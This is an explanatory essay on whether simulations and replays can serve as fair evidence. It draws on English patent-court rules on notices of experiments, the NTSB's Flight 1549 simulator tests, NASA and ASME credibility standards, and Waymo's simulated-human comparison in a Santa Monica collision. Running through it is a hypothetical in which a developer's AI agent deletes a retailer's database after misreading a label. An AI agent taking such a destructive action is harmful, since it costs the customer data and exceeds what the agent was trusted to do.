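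The same rules apply to computer simulations. In *Consafe Engineering (UK) Ltd v Emtunga UK Ltd* (1999), a Patents Court case, Mr Justice Pumfrey applied them to finite element analysis, in which a computer divides a structure into small pieces to calculate how it behaves under load. Mr Justice Birss did the same in *Electromagnetic Geoservices v Petroleum Geo-Services* (2016), a dispute about finding oil under the seabed, where the evidence included a computer model of electromagnetic waves passing through rock layers.

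The parties in that case had apparently expected the main fact in the notice to be that running a program gave a certain result. EPLAW's *UK* (2016) recounts that Birss wanted the notice to include every step leading to the final fact, so that the court could see why the result mattered. AmeriKat's *Mr Justice Birss shines light on experiments and scientific advisers* (2016) points out that a party may need permission to amend its notice if it later wants the same experiment to prove something else. Birss also accepted a substitute for the witnessed repeat. Bird & Bird's *Patents* explains that a party could give the other side all the input data and the software and let them run the model themselves. Van Graafeiland asked for roughly this in his *Perma* dissent.

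The Unified Patent Court, which hears patent cases for a number of European Union countries, puts the steps in a different order. According to Bird & Bird's *A guide to the UPC and the UP*, parties may try things out in private but must wait for the court's order before performing the experiment meant to prove the fact. The protocol is therefore settled before that experiment produces a result.

### The dispute over preparatory runs

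A witnessed repeat shows that an experiment works as described, but not how many other versions the party tried first. Kluwer Patent Blog's *The Edges of Mayne Pharma explored* describes a hypothetical company that wants to prove that an old recipe inevitably produces a patented substance. Its scientists fail about a dozen times, happen to find the right stirring time and proportions, and then succeed easily. The result looks inevitable if the other side sees only the final protocol.

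English judges have disagreed about whether the company must disclose the failures. *Element Six Technologies Ltd v IIa Technologies Pte Ltd* (Yeo, 2018), a Singapore ruling on the same question, traces the dispute to two cases from 1996. In one of them, *Honeywell*, Mr Justice Jacob thought it could hardly be right for a party to suppress experiments that went against it. The party in that case had avoided a direct test and offered a convoluted one, so he inferred that the missing evidence was unhelpful to it.

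Mr Justice Laddie took the opposite view in *Electrolux*, because parties abandon experiments for many innocent reasons. The result may be unclear, the expert may be a dreadful witness, or the lawyers may find a simpler way to make the point. If judges drew conclusions from abandoned experiments, parties would have to explain each one, perhaps by revealing their lawyers' advice and calling more experts, and everyone's costs would rise.

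The other objection is legal privilege, which protects confidential work done for a lawsuit so that a party can investigate the weaknesses in its own case without handing the results to its opponent. A company that had to disclose every bad result might stop running tests whose outcome it could not predict.

Pumfrey sided largely with Jacob in *Mayne Pharma v Debiopharm* (2006), a case about a colorectal cancer drug. Mayne Pharma said that following earlier published instructions inevitably led to the patented process. New Law Journal's *Confidentiality too far* (2018) notes that Debiopharm had tried the notified experiments and could not reproduce them. Pumfrey held that a party that serves a notice of experiments gives up privilege over the preparatory runs that led to them. He reasoned that experiments differ from expert opinions because they are supposed to provide an objective check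 on the experts, and he wanted the court to see the full story.

Later judges have kept the disclosure rule. In 2017 Birss extended it beyond cases where a party claims that a result is inevitable. But in the same litigation, *Magnesium Elektron v Neo Chemicals*, a deputy judge, Daniel Alexander, refused to order disclosure of the whole research programme behind an experiment. He thought disclosure was clearly right where a party claims that a result is inevitable, and also where results may vary from run to run, because a party should not be able to show only the runs that suit it. In other cases he wanted courts to be more cautious about ordering it.

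In July 2026, Mellor (2026) followed Alexander in *Merck Sharp & Dohme (UK) Limited v Halozyme, Inc*. Halozyme wanted to prove that an enzyme in a Merck cancer treatment was at least 120 percent as active as an unmodified version. It disclosed the preliminary experiments that had set the test conditions, and parts of two other experiments that amounted to extra runs because they had used the same conditions. Merck suspected that Halozyme had picked the comparison enzyme that gave the best result, and asked for more, including records of any attempts to make other enzymes for the comparison. Halozyme's solicitor stated that Halozyme had tested Merck's enzyme against no other sequence, and Mellor refused the request.

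He reasoned that if one valid comparison proved infringement, a failed comparison with a different enzyme would not undo that proof. Merck was also free to run its own experiments to show that the other enzymes were hard to make. Both points make sense between two drug companies with laboratories, but neither would help the retailer much.

### A developer's replay under the same procedure

The retailer's claim would not go to the Patents Court. Another English judge could order similar steps under general case management powers, but would not have to.

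If a judge did, the developer's notice would have to state each assumption behind the comparison as a separate fact, including that the rebuilt database was close enough to the real one. It would not be enough to state that 200 restarts with the wrong label gave twelve deletions and 200 with the right label gave none. The retailer could then admit the facts it did not dispute and concentrate on the database.

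The developer would also have to decide whether to report only deletion rates in its notice or also claim that the label caused the loss. If it claims causation, the retailer can argue that runs with a confirmation prompt bear on the same issue and that the developer must disclose them too.

A witnessed repeat is harder to judge than most chemistry experiments because the model's output varies randomly. If the true deletion rate is 6 percent, another 200 restarts would usually produce 6 to 19 deletions. The notice should therefore state, before anyone runs the repeat, the number of restarts and the range of results that would count as confirmation.

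Repeating the runs in front of the retailer's expert would reveal whether the developer had picked its luckiest batch of 200, but not whether it had tried 30 versions of the rebuilt database and kept the one that made the label look most important. That effect would probably appear again, because the developer chose the settings that produce it. Only disclosure of the preparatory runs protects against this, and the English cases suggest how a judge might treat those runs.

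| What the developer ran | Probable treatment |
|---|---|
| Trials of different restart points, temperatures or backups, to settle the final settings | The developer must disclose them as preparatory runs. |
| Further restarts with the same settings as the reported ones | The developer must disclose them, because the result varies from run to run. |
| Restarts with a confirmation prompt in place of a corrected label | Privilege probably protects them as a separate experiment, unless the notice makes a broad claim about cause. |
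| Restarts during a routine review, before anyone expected a lawsuit | Privilege does not protect them, so the ordinary rules of disclosure apply. |

The narrow reading does the most harm over the confirmation prompt. Unlike Merck, which could make enzymes for itself, the retailer cannot restart the developer's agent. A fair judge would let the retailer's expert add runs to the witnessed repeat, including some with the original label and a confirmation prompt. This would also preserve the developer's privilege, because the retailer would get new results instead of the developer's old ones.

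The form of disclosure also matters. In the Singapore case, one party had split a spreadsheet of more than a million values across A4 pages and supplied it as a PDF. Yeo ordered that party to produce the data in usable form and to disclose how it had actually calibrated its instruments, because the manuals were not enough. The equivalents for a replay are machine-readable transcripts and the exact settings of the software that ran the model.

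#### Secret weights

Disclosing all the inputs and the software, as Birss suggested, would mean handing over the model's weights, which may be the most valuable thing the developer owns. Patent litigants also have trade secrets, and the Patents Court (2026) encourages them to agree on "confidentiality clubs", which limit access to named people under strict terms. In *Mayne Pharma*, Pumfrey ordered disclosure to the other side's expert. Restricting access in these ways may work for prompts, scaffolding and transcripts. But a developer would strongly resist disclosing weights even on those terms, and the retailer's expert might not have the hardware to run them.

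The practical alternative is to repeat the experiment on the developer's own computers, with the retailer's expert choosing the inputs and keeping a copy of every output. The expert would still have to trust that the model on the machine was the one from the incident. The expert could check this against a cryptographic fingerprint of the weights, but only if the developer had recorded one at the time.

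The Patents Court makes a related demand of defendants who describe a product to it. It expects a signed statement from somebody personally acquainted with the facts, who confirms that the description is true and complete and may have to face cross-examination. An engineer could sign such a statement about the model version, the prompts and the settings, but nobody could honestly sign one about how the weights turn a label into a deletion. A company that builds its agent on another firm's model could not even vouch for the version. The court's guide allows a party to verify the parts it can and give disclosure on the rest. Requiring a signed statement would at least have prevented the arrangement in *Bates*, where other people passed on what Jenkins knew.

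#### Expense

Experienced patent lawyers avoid experiments unless they need them, according to Kluwer Patent Blog, because experiments are very expensive, may fail in front of the opponent and often turn out to be irrelevant. A replay may also be expensive to set up, since it requires rebuilding the database and paying experts. For a small retailer, the experts alone could cost more than the lost data was worth. Once the environment exists, though, each further restart costs little.

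Laddie's argument about cost is weaker for developers' simulations, because a laboratory has to search notebooks and interview scientists to reconstruct what it tried, while a developer's software can log every run automatically. Disclosure is also more necessary because simulations are so easy to repeat. The chemists in the example gave up or succeeded after a dozen or so attempts, but a developer could try thousands of variations over a weekend and put one of them in its notice.

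## US Airways Flight 1549 and the engineering standards for simulations

In the English patent cases, one party repeats its experiment while its opponent watches. American air accident investigators did something similar in April 2009, when they used Airbus's own simulators in France to study a question about an Airbus plane. The airline, the pilots' union and the French authorities took part.

In January 2009, US Airways Flight 1549, an Airbus A320, hit a flock of geese shortly after takeoff from LaGuardia Airport in New York. Both engines lost almost all their thrust. About three and a half minutes later, the captain, Chesley Sullenberger, landed on the Hudson River, and all 155 people on board survived. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates such accidents, wanted to know whether the aircraft could have glided to a runway instead. The board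 could not answer this from the flight recorders because the crew had not tried it, so it needed a counterfactual simulation.

### The runs in Toulouse

The tests took place from 14 to 16 April 2009 at Airbus's training centre in Toulouse. The NTSB's accident report, AAR-10/03, lists the members of the working group: NTSB staff, Airbus, US Airways, the US Airline Pilots Association and the BEA, France's accident investigation agency. The group used two A320 simulators, a moving one for training pilots and a fixed one for engineering work.

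The group matched the wind, temperature, weight and balance to those of the accident flight, and the pilots flew the same departure up to the loss of thrust. They then followed the airline's checklist for a double engine failure. The group had fully briefed them on the manoeuvre, so they knew what would happen and how they would respond. The board does not identify the pilots who tried to reach a runway, but ABC7 News' *NTSB* describes those who succeeded as Airbus test pilots.

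In the engineering simulator, the pilots made 20 attempts to reach LaGuardia or Teterboro, a smaller airport in New Jersey. Each attempt started just before the engines failed. The group discarded five because of poor data or simulator malfunctions. In the other 15, the pilots turned towards an airport immediately, and eight of those attempts ended in a safe landing. The group also made one run with a 35-second delay before the turn.

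| Runway and timing | Runs | Successful landings |
|---|---|---|
| LaGuardia 13, immediate turn | 7 | 5 |
| LaGuardia 22, immediate turn | 6 | 2 |
| Teterboro 19, immediate turn | 2 | 1 |
| LaGuardia 13, turn after 35 seconds | 1 | 0 |

Because the board disclosed that it had discarded five runs, readers can calculate how much those runs could have changed the result. The success rate for immediate turns was 53 percent without them. It would have been 40 percent if all five had failed and 65 percent if all five had succeeded, so in either case a return was possible but far from certain.

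### Why the delay decided the answer

How far an airliner can glide without thrust depends on its height and speed. Flight 1549 was about 4.5 miles from the nearer end of LaGuardia's runway 22 when it hit the geese, and it climbed no higher than about 3,060 feet. The eight simulated landings suggest that it could only just have reached a runway if the pilot had turned at once. CBS News reported that a flight that did so would have made it "barely".

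Waiting uses up that small margin in two ways. At 190 knots, an aircraft covers about 1.8 nautical miles in 35 seconds, and if it is flying away from the airport, the pilot has to cover that distance again after turning back. The aircraft also loses height. The flight recorder shows that the real aircraft fell from 3,060 to 1,650 feet in 40 seconds while its speed rose from 185 to 210 knots. A simple energy calculation shows that trading the added speed for height would recover only about 440 of the 1,400 feet.

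The 35 seconds represented the time a crew needs to recognise the problem and choose a response. Sullenberger took control 12 seconds after the bird strike and called for the checklist five seconds later. The first officer then spent 30 to 40 seconds trying to restart the engines. They could not be restarted, but neither pilot could have known that. About a minute after the strike, Sullenberger told controllers that he doubted they could reach LaGuardia.

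The pilots in Toulouse did not have to work any of this out. Richard Deeds, a retired pilot and safety consultant, made the same objection to ABC7 News, saying the test pilots had studied and planned everything in advance.

A pilot who already knew that the engines would not recover could have reached a runway about half the time, but a pilot who had to find that out first probably could not have. Some news reports missed this distinction. MPR News' *A final look at Flight 1549* (2010) reported that tests showed Sullenberger "could have made it back safely", although it also quoted Airbus's more careful filing. Airbus called a return to runway 13 technically feasible but thought the pilots had made the right decision.

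The NTSB agreed with the pilots. It concluded that ditching "provided the highest probability that the accident would be survivable".

The one delayed run is weak evidence for this. Two of the seven immediate attempts at the same runway also failed, so a single failure would not have been surprising even if the delay had made no difference. The conclusion is still convincing because it agrees with the physics, and because the decision to ditch did not depend only on the odds of reaching a runway. Turning back meant gliding over Manhattan, where falling short could also have killed people on the ground. Sullenberger told investigators that turning towards LaGuardia would have been irrevocable.

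The retailer could face a similar argument if the developer claims that an attentive employee would have stopped the agent before its thirty-first step, and shows a tester doing so. The test is weak evidence if the tester knew that a deletion was coming. Even if the tester didn't know, the developer would have to decide how long a normal employee takes to notice the problem, just as a company that compares its self-driving car with a simulated human driver has to choose that driver's reaction time.

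### Intended use and the domain of validation

Engineers have written standards for the separate issue of whether a simulator can answer a question like the board's at all. NASA developed its standard partly in response to the investigation into the 2003 breakup of the space shuttle *Columbia*. The current version, from 2024, has 43 requirements.

The process starts with the simulation's intended use, meaning what it should represent and which decisions it will inform. After testing the simulation, the developers record its permissible uses. Anyone who later wants to use it for another purpose must check that purpose against the record. If they go outside the permissible uses or the domain of validation, they must attach a warning that states which limit they exceeded, by how much, and how this is likely to affect the results.

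In its account of the Toulouse tests, the board does not say what Airbus had validated either simulator for. This matters because the conditions were unusual. The damaged engines kept turning, with the left fan at 35 percent of its rated speed and the right at 15 percent, and any remaining thrust would have lengthened the glide. The board does not explain how the simulators represented that thrust. Measurements from real flights with this kind of damage must have been scarce.

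The board did caution that the simulations left out reaction time, which was probably the more important limitation for judging Sullenberger. A reader trying to judge how far the aircraft could glide would want the missing information about the simulators.

### Comparison with measurements

When engineers validate a simulation, they compare simulated values with measured ones, and both are uncertain. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) has a 2009 standard on this for fluid dynamics and heat transfer, which DIN Media's *ASME standards* lists as current, with a 2024 modification. ASME's *Industrial Flows* sets out the elements behind the method: checks on the code and its numerical solution, the effect of uncertain inputs, the uncertainty of the experiment, and a measure for comparing the simulated and experimental results.

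The standard combines them in two short formulas. If S is the simulated value and D the measured one, the comparison error is

E = S − D

and the uncertainty of that comparison is

u_val = √(u_num² + u_input² + u_D²)

where the three terms are the uncertainties from numerical approximation, from the inputs and from the measurement. The simulation's own error probably lies somewhere around E, within a range set by u_val.

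Suppose a simulator predicts that an aircraft loses 1,500 feet in a gliding turn, and a test flight measures a loss of 1,560 feet. E is then −60 feet. If the three uncertainties are 10, 40 and 30 feet, u_val is about 51 feet, so the simulator probably understates the loss by 9 to 111 feet. If a pilot clears the edge of the airfield by 50 feet in this simulator, that is not enough to show that the real aircraft would have made it.

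The Toulouse tests included one useful comparison with the real flight. Pilots also practised landing on the river, aiming for a descent angle of 0.5 degrees at touchdown, in line with the assumptions behind the A320's certification for ditching. In 11 of the 12 usable runs, the angle was between 1.5 and 3.6 degrees. The real aircraft hit the water at 3.4 degrees, within that range. This is encouraging, but it is a single measurement, and it concerns the last moments before touchdown, not how far a damaged A320 can glide.

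A developer is likely to have weak measurements for checking a simulation of an AI agent. If live sessions rarely reach the context in which the agent deletes a database, the developer has few real cases to compare with its replays. It could still compare more common behaviour, such as how often the agent checks a label before issuing a command.

NASA grades this evidence on a scale from 0 to 4. The right-hand column applies the scale to a sandbox reconstruction of the retailer's case.

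| Level | NASA's condition | The retailer's case |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | All outputs compare well with the real system, in its real environment and over its full range of operation. | The agent acts in the sandbox as it does in logs from every kind of live session. |
| 3 | The key outputs compare well with the real system in a representative environment. | Deletion rates match those of the deployed agent in a realistic trial. |
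| 2 | The key outputs compare well with a sufficiently similar system. | Deletion rates match those of a closely related agent. |
| 1 | The design addresses the problem and is sound on paper. | Engineers agree that the imitation database has the features that matter. |
| 0 | There is insufficient evidence. | The developer supplies only its result. |

### Inputs, sensitivity and review

NASA also requires a record of each input's pedigree, meaning where it came from and what was done to it before it entered the simulation. The wind in the Toulouse runs could have a good pedigree, because weather stations measure wind. The 35-second delay is a judgement about people, and the board explains what it represents but not how it chose 35 seconds.

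When a number is uncertain, engineers use sensitivity analysis, which means varying the number to see whether the answer changes. This would have considerably improved the Flight 1549 study. The group could have flown several runs at each of four delays, 5, 10, 20 and 35 seconds, to find the delay at which landings stopped succeeding. If landings failed after only five seconds, nobody could reasonably blame the crew, and the exact choice of 35 seconds would not matter. If pilots could still land after 30 seconds, the board's conclusion would depend heavily on whether 35 seconds was the right delay.

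NASA's top grade for sensitivity analysis requires results for more than half of the inputs and settings, including the most influential ones, and for many combinations of them. In the retailer's case, for example, the "staging" label might lead to deletions only when the database also contains no recent orders, which could happen if the developer rebuilds it from an old backup. A developer that tests the label and the age of the backup separately could miss this.

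Under the standard, anyone who reports results to decision makers must include a numerical estimate of the uncertainty, a description of it in words, or a clear statement that neither exists. A developer could comply by admitting that it has neither, and that admission would be very useful to the retailer's lawyer.

The top grade for independent review requires outsiders to assess the evidence and reproduce the results. NASA does not require reviews, only a record of any that take place, and it sets no minimum grade on any factor. It also advises against combining the grades, so a developer should not use excellent code checks to make up for having no measurements from real sessions.

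These ideas were not designed with language models in mind, although NASA has added guidance on AI models to the accompanying handbook.

### Simulations of automated cars

Car regulators now apply similar checks. On 24 June 2026, the UN forum on vehicle rules established a global technical regulation on automated driving. The session records on GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) list twelve votes in favour, including the United States, China, Japan and the European Union, and three abstentions.

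Manufacturers of driverless vehicles must show that their virtual testing tools meet strict credibility criteria, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The regulation also requires tests on tracks and real roads in addition to simulation. According to a GlobalAutoRegs summary of a late amendment, manufacturers must document the scope and limitations of each simulation toolchain, the set of programs that produce a simulated drive. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's guide to the draft, notes that manufacturers' safety management must undergo periodic independent audits, both internal and external.

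A parallel regulation, No. 185, applies the same technical requirements under a different treaty. The UN (2026) circulated it to the treaty's members on 30 July, and it will bind those that do not opt out. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), amended in March 2026, sets the EU's own rules for approving fully automated vehicles and also covers the credibility of simulation tools. A separate UN regulation on driver assistance systems has an appendix of principles for judging virtual toolchains.

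The manufacturer completes a credibility assessment under these rules before any particular crash, so the assessment has the independence from litigation that Kozinski valued in *Daubert*. Developers of AI agents could gain the same advantage by validating their replay tools before the first serious incident.

### What the standards do not supply

Meeting these standards shows that a simulation suits a class of uses, but does not by itself show that somebody chose the right inputs for one event. A perfectly validated A320 simulator would still have given opposite answers for a delay of zero and a delay of 35 seconds, and each answer could have been correct for its delay. Similarly, a replay tool could match thousands of live sessions and still mislead a court about the retailer's session if the developer rebuilt the database badly.

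The standards also leave users to choose which question a simulation should answer. ASME describes one family of its standards as covering accuracy but "not end application requirements". An engineer can use the standards to check the developer's runs with a corrected label, but not to decide whether a confirmation prompt needs testing too.

NASA wrote its standard for people who need to make good decisions about their own spacecraft and could lose a crew if they fool themselves. A developer in a lawsuit, however, may benefit from a misleading result. So besides meeting the standards, the developer needs to disclose its preparatory runs and let someone else choose what to test.

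For a car crash, the most useful part of the new UN rules may be the requirement, reported by UN News, that automated vehicles carry a system that stores safety-relevant data. With a good record, an investigator has to assume fewer inputs when simulating the crash.

### The party system

The Toulouse group is an example of the NTSB's party system, in which the board invites organisations with relevant knowledge to join an investigation. These parties contribute staff, data and equipment, and may submit their own conclusions, but the board leads the investigation and adopts the findings.

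The advantage of involving the manufacturer is access to its tools and data. In *Manufacturer's perspective*, a tutorial for accident investigators, Urdiroz (2012) of Airbus lists what a manufacturer can provide: engineering analyses, simulators, and aircraft data from sources other than the flight recorders. The board would have struggled to find an A320 engineering simulator without Airbus's help.

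The NTSB's report included findings unfavourable to Airbus, even though the company had helped with the investigation. In the ditching runs on Airbus's own simulator, only one pilot achieved the gentle touchdown that certification assumed. He was an Airbus test pilot, who came in fast, levelled off a few feet above the water and let the aircraft slow down. The NTSB also found that Airbus had never considered writing a checklist for a double engine failure at low altitude, and it recommended that regulators require one.

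But the board depended on Airbus for the simulator as well as the building. Observers could see how the pilots flew, but could not tell whether the simulator's equations overstated how far the plane could glide. If they did, everyone who watched the eight landings would have drawn the same wrong conclusion. Only a comparison with flight data, or with a simulator built by someone else, would have exposed the error.

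In another part of the investigation, Airbus itself simulated the last 300 feet of the flight and reported that the aircraft had performed as designed. The simulation also indicated that the flight control system's stall protection had weakened the effect of Sullenberger's attempts to raise the nose just before touchdown. The board's account of its tests covers this simulation in two sentences, with no estimate of error and no mention of an independent repeat. Airbus's simulation is close to a developer's replay of its own agent. The main safeguard was that the flight recorder had captured the captain's control inputs and the aircraft's movements, so the board could check the simulation against them.

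The system also works less well when the parties want the same answer. On the runway question, the union had reason to defend the captain, the airline had no reason to want its crew blamed, and Airbus supported his decision in its filing. That agreement, and the absence of passengers from the group, may help explain why nobody insisted on a second run with the 35-second delay.

Courts cannot adopt the board's conclusions either, because federal law bars its accident reports from civil suits for damages. The parties have to prove the cause with their own experts, although they can usually use the investigators' factual material.

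An auditor could still use this arrangement for the retailer's dispute. The auditor would set the questions and write the findings, the developer would supply the agent and the engineers, and the retailer's expert would help choose the runs. Independent evidence would be harder to get, because the agent's session log is usually on the developer's servers. Before the board went to Toulouse, it had reconstructed the flight from the cockpit voice recorder, the flight data recorder, airport radar and a surveillance camera on a Manhattan pier, none of which Airbus controlled.

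## Waymo's Santa Monica collision and the simulated human driver

After Flight 1549, the National Transportation Safety Board, a public agency, used simulators lent by Airbus to investigate whether another pilot could have reached a runway. In January 2026, Waymo used its own software to answer a similar question about its car's collision in Santa Monica, and published the answer in one sentence.

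Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent, Alphabet, runs driverless taxis. At about 8:30 a.m. on 23 January, one of them dropped off a passenger at an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, then drove north on 24th Street with nobody inside. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), five vehicles were queuing in the opposite lane. A nine-year-old girl got out of the fifth and crossed quickly between it and the large SUV in front. The Waymo, travelling at 17 mph, braked but struck her near its right headlight. She reported minor injuries.

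The speed limit was 25 mph where the car hit her and 15 mph in the adjacent part of the school zone, about 40 feet further south. The car had just come from that direction, and at 17 mph it would have covered 40 feet in 1.6 seconds. The NTSB's summary doesn't give the car's speed in the 15 mph part.

### What Waymo published

Waymo stated on 28 January, in *A commitment to transparency and road safety*, that its car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. It added that, according to its "peer-reviewed model", a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph. It called the difference "a demonstration of the material safety benefit" of its system.

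The post does not name the model. It also omits how far away the girl was when she became visible, how long the car and the simulated human each took to start braking, how fast the simulated human was driving beforehand, and any range around the 14 mph figure. The Robot Report noted that the figure was difficult to verify because Waymo had released no video.

Investigators have more evidence than the public does. The NTSB has footage from the car and a school surveillance camera, and it reports the same approach speed as Waymo. Its summary does not give an impact speed, so Waymo is currently the only source for both the actual impact speed of 6 mph and the simulated one of 14 mph.

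Waymo and the Santa Monica police are parties to the NTSB's investigation. The board had not determined a probable cause when it published its preliminary account on 3 March. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates car safety federally, opened its own inquiry, PE26001, on 28 January. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) mentions other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. The agency is investigating whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" there, and whether Waymo's cars obey posted speed limits around schools.

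NHTSA later asked Waymo for video of the 30 seconds before contact. It also asked Waymo to describe every simulation, test and analysis related to the incident and to hand over all the documents, including drafts. English patent judges order similar disclosure of preparatory runs. The public text of Waymo's reply contains the questions but not the answers, probably because of redactions. The regulator may therefore be able to check the 14 mph figure, but the public cannot.

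Neither agency appears to have published a finding. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) describes a separate NHTSA inquiry, opened in November, into how Waymo's cars behave around school buses.

### How the simulated human decides when to brake

Waymo introduced a simulated driver called NIEON, short for "non-impaired, eyes on conflict", in September 2022. This driver is never drunk, sleepy or distracted, and Waymo's *Benchmarking AV Safety* acknowledges that no such person exists. One part of the model sets when the driver responds, and another sets how hard it brakes or swerves.

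The timing comes from *Modeling Road User Response Timing in Naturalistic Traffic Conflicts* (2022), by Engström, Liu and colleagues, who all worked for Waymo. Earlier researchers often gave drivers a fixed reaction time, such as 1.25 seconds for an unexpected event. Engström and colleagues objected that people respond faster when a danger develops faster, and that on a real road it is often unclear when to start measuring reaction time.

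They address both problems by modeling the driver's surprise. A driver expects, for instance, that the car ahead will keep moving. Evidence against that expectation builds up until the driver abandons it and acts. They measure response time from the first surprising evidence, and the driver responds sooner if the evidence arrives quickly.

To put numbers on this, annotators watched recordings of real conflicts and marked three moments: the first surprising evidence (T₁), the point at which the danger had become certain (T₂), and the start of braking or steering. The time from T₁ to T₂ is the ramp-up time. A straight line fitted to the results gives

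response time = 0.63 s + 0.47 × ramp-up time

The response comes after 0.63 seconds if the danger is obvious at once, and after 1.10 seconds if the danger takes a full second to become obvious.

The line is based on 36 events from a large American study that recorded volunteers' everyday driving. All 36 were rear-end crashes or near crashes, so none resembles a child stepping out from behind an SUV. Waymo later fitted similar models to other kinds of conflict using more driving data, but it did not say in its January post which model it used.

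The annotation also involves judgement. When two annotators differed by less than 0.3 seconds, the first set the final value after considering the other's. Errors of that size can average out over 36 events. But for a single collision, someone has to mark T₁ and T₂ afresh, and an error of 0.3 seconds would be enough to erase the difference between Waymo's car and its simulated human, as calculated below.

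### The simulated human inherits the car's speed

Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues added the braking and swerving to the simulated driver in *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*. When the driver brakes, its deceleration increases steadily for just over a quarter of a second, up to a maximum of 8.3 m/s², or about 0.85 g. They derived these values from human crashes and near crashes.

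The simulated driver makes no choices until the emergency begins. It then starts with the Waymo car's speed and position, including any slowing down that Waymo's software has already done. Scanlon and colleagues, also Waymo employees, state this openly and have a good reason for it. They wanted to compare emergency responses, and different starting speeds would muddle the comparison.

Waymo's researchers tested the simulated human driver on fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, from 2008 to 2017. An outside engineering firm reconstructed 91 crashes without knowing who would use the results or why, which is a better safeguard than most developers offer. The researchers then put Waymo's software in the place of 39 drivers who had been responding to someone else's unexpected move. In three of those cases, another vehicle struck the car from behind and nothing would have helped.

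| Stage | Waymo's software | Simulated human |
|---|---|---|
| Avoided through early caution, with no emergency | 20 | Credited with the same 20 |
| Emergencies that remained | 16 | 16 |
| Emergencies in which it avoided the crash | 12 | 10 |
| Reduction in serious injury risk across the 16 | 93% | 84% |

The comparison with a simulated human leaves out early caution, which prevented more of these crashes than emergency braking and swerving did. Both of the extra crashes that Waymo's software avoided were at intersections. In the emergencies involving pedestrians, the software and the simulated human both avoided every collision.

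In one crash, the real driver had been travelling just below the speed limit. The simulated human inherited the speed of Waymo's software, which was driving at the limit. Although the simulated human was always attentive, this higher speed made the injury risk slightly higher than in the real crash.

Scanlon and colleagues caution readers to treat the comparison only as an evaluation of how the software acts once a conflict has emerged. Waymo's post about the Santa Monica collision does not include this caution.

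### Which model gave 14 mph

NIEON very probably produced the figure. KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* quotes Waymo's sentence with the words "peer-reviewed model" linked to the company's 2022 post about NIEON. A newer model, ReD (Reference Driver), is a less likely source because Waymo and Delft University of Technology published its peer-reviewed paper only in 2026, months after the collision.

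Knowing the benchmark's name is not enough to reproduce the number, because Waymo can adjust the benchmark and has not said which setting it used for Santa Monica. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) explains that changing the 0.63 seconds in the formula, or its equivalent for another type of conflict, makes the benchmark stricter or more lenient, roughly like choosing a faster or slower percentile of human drivers.

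Peer review of a model also does not cover every later use of it. Reviewers in 2022 could assess the theory and the Chandler results, but they could not check whether someone had correctly marked the moment a girl became visible in 2026. The description also slightly overstates the Chandler study's peer-review status. Waymo called it peer-reviewed in 2022, but the engineering society SAE lists the paper by Scanlon and colleagues for publication on 7 April 2026, ten weeks after the Santa Monica post.

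### The braking arithmetic

A simplified calculation shows how much depends on the approach speed. It is an illustration and not a reconstruction, and it makes these assumptions:

- The car and the human both approach at 17 mph (7.60 m/s). The NTSB and Waymo agree on the car's speed, and NIEON as published would inherit it.
- They hit the girl at exactly 6 and 14 mph. These are Waymo's figures, rounded.
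- Both brake at a constant 0.8 g (7.85 m/s²) from the first instant. This is a guess at hard braking on a dry road.
- The car starts braking 0.2 seconds after the girl becomes visible. This is also a guess.
- She appears at the same distance in every run and stays in the car's path, and nobody swerves.

A vehicle that slows from speed v to speed u at a constant rate a covers the distance

d = (v² − u²) / 2a

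Slowing from 17 to 6 mph takes 3.22 metres, and slowing from 17 to 14 mph takes 1.18 metres. The simulated human therefore starts braking 2.04 metres later than the Waymo car. At 17 mph (7.60 m/s), that is a delay of 0.27 seconds, which accounts for the whole difference between the two impact speeds.

If the car's own delay was 0.2 seconds, the human's was 0.47 seconds. (This is unrelated to the 0.47 in the response time formula, which is a slope.) On the same assumption, the girl was 0.2 × 7.60 + 3.22 = 4.74 metres away when she became visible.

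If the same human driver approaches at 12 mph (5.36 m/s) with the same delay, the car travels 2.52 metres before the brakes come on and another 1.83 metres while braking. It stops after 4.35 metres, about 40 centimetres short of her.

| Approach speed | Simulated human (0.47 s delay) | Waymo's car (0.2 s delay) |
|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | Hits at 25 mph, before braking | Hits at 21 mph |
| 20 mph | Hits at 19 mph | Hits at 13 mph |
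| 17 mph | Hits at 14 mph | Hits at 6 mph |
| 15 mph | Hits at 10 mph | Stops |
| 12 mph | Stops | Stops |

The 12 mph result doesn't depend on the exact guesses. It holds for any delay in the car longer than about 0.02 seconds. If both drivers build up their braking as Scanlon and colleagues describe, the gap between them shrinks to 0.25 seconds and the slower human stops about 70 centimetres short.

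The 14 mph figure is less robust because it is sensitive to the simulated driver's response time. In this example, a human who responded a tenth of a second sooner would have hit the girl at about 12 mph, and one who responded a tenth of a second later would have hit her at about 16 mph. Real attentive drivers' response times differ by far more than that, so Waymo should have published a range.

Going by Waymo's own two speeds, its car would have stopped before reaching the girl if it had been travelling about 1 mph slower and had braked just as hard from the same spot. Under constant braking, the distance covered is proportional to the difference between the squares of the initial and final speeds. For the Waymo, that difference was 17² − 6² = 253, and the square root of 253 is 15.9, so the car would have stopped in time from any speed below 15.9 mph. This calculation doesn't require the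 0.8 g or the 0.2 seconds.

That does not make 17 mph unlawful or careless, since the limit there was 25 mph. In this example, a human driving at the limit would have hit her at full speed. The human can look much better or much worse than Waymo's car depending on the approach speed chosen, and Waymo's comparison gives the human the same approach speed as the car.

### Caution before the emergency

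Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who specialises in self-driving car safety, made the main criticism in Axios' *Robot vs. human*. He argued that a careful, competent human would have adjusted to the chaos of a school drop-off, or taken another route, and so not needed a panic stop. He also noted that young drivers have quicker reflexes than old ones but much worse safety records. Missy Cummings, a former safety adviser at NHTSA, wanted Waymo to release the video, partly to show what the girl was doing before she emerged.

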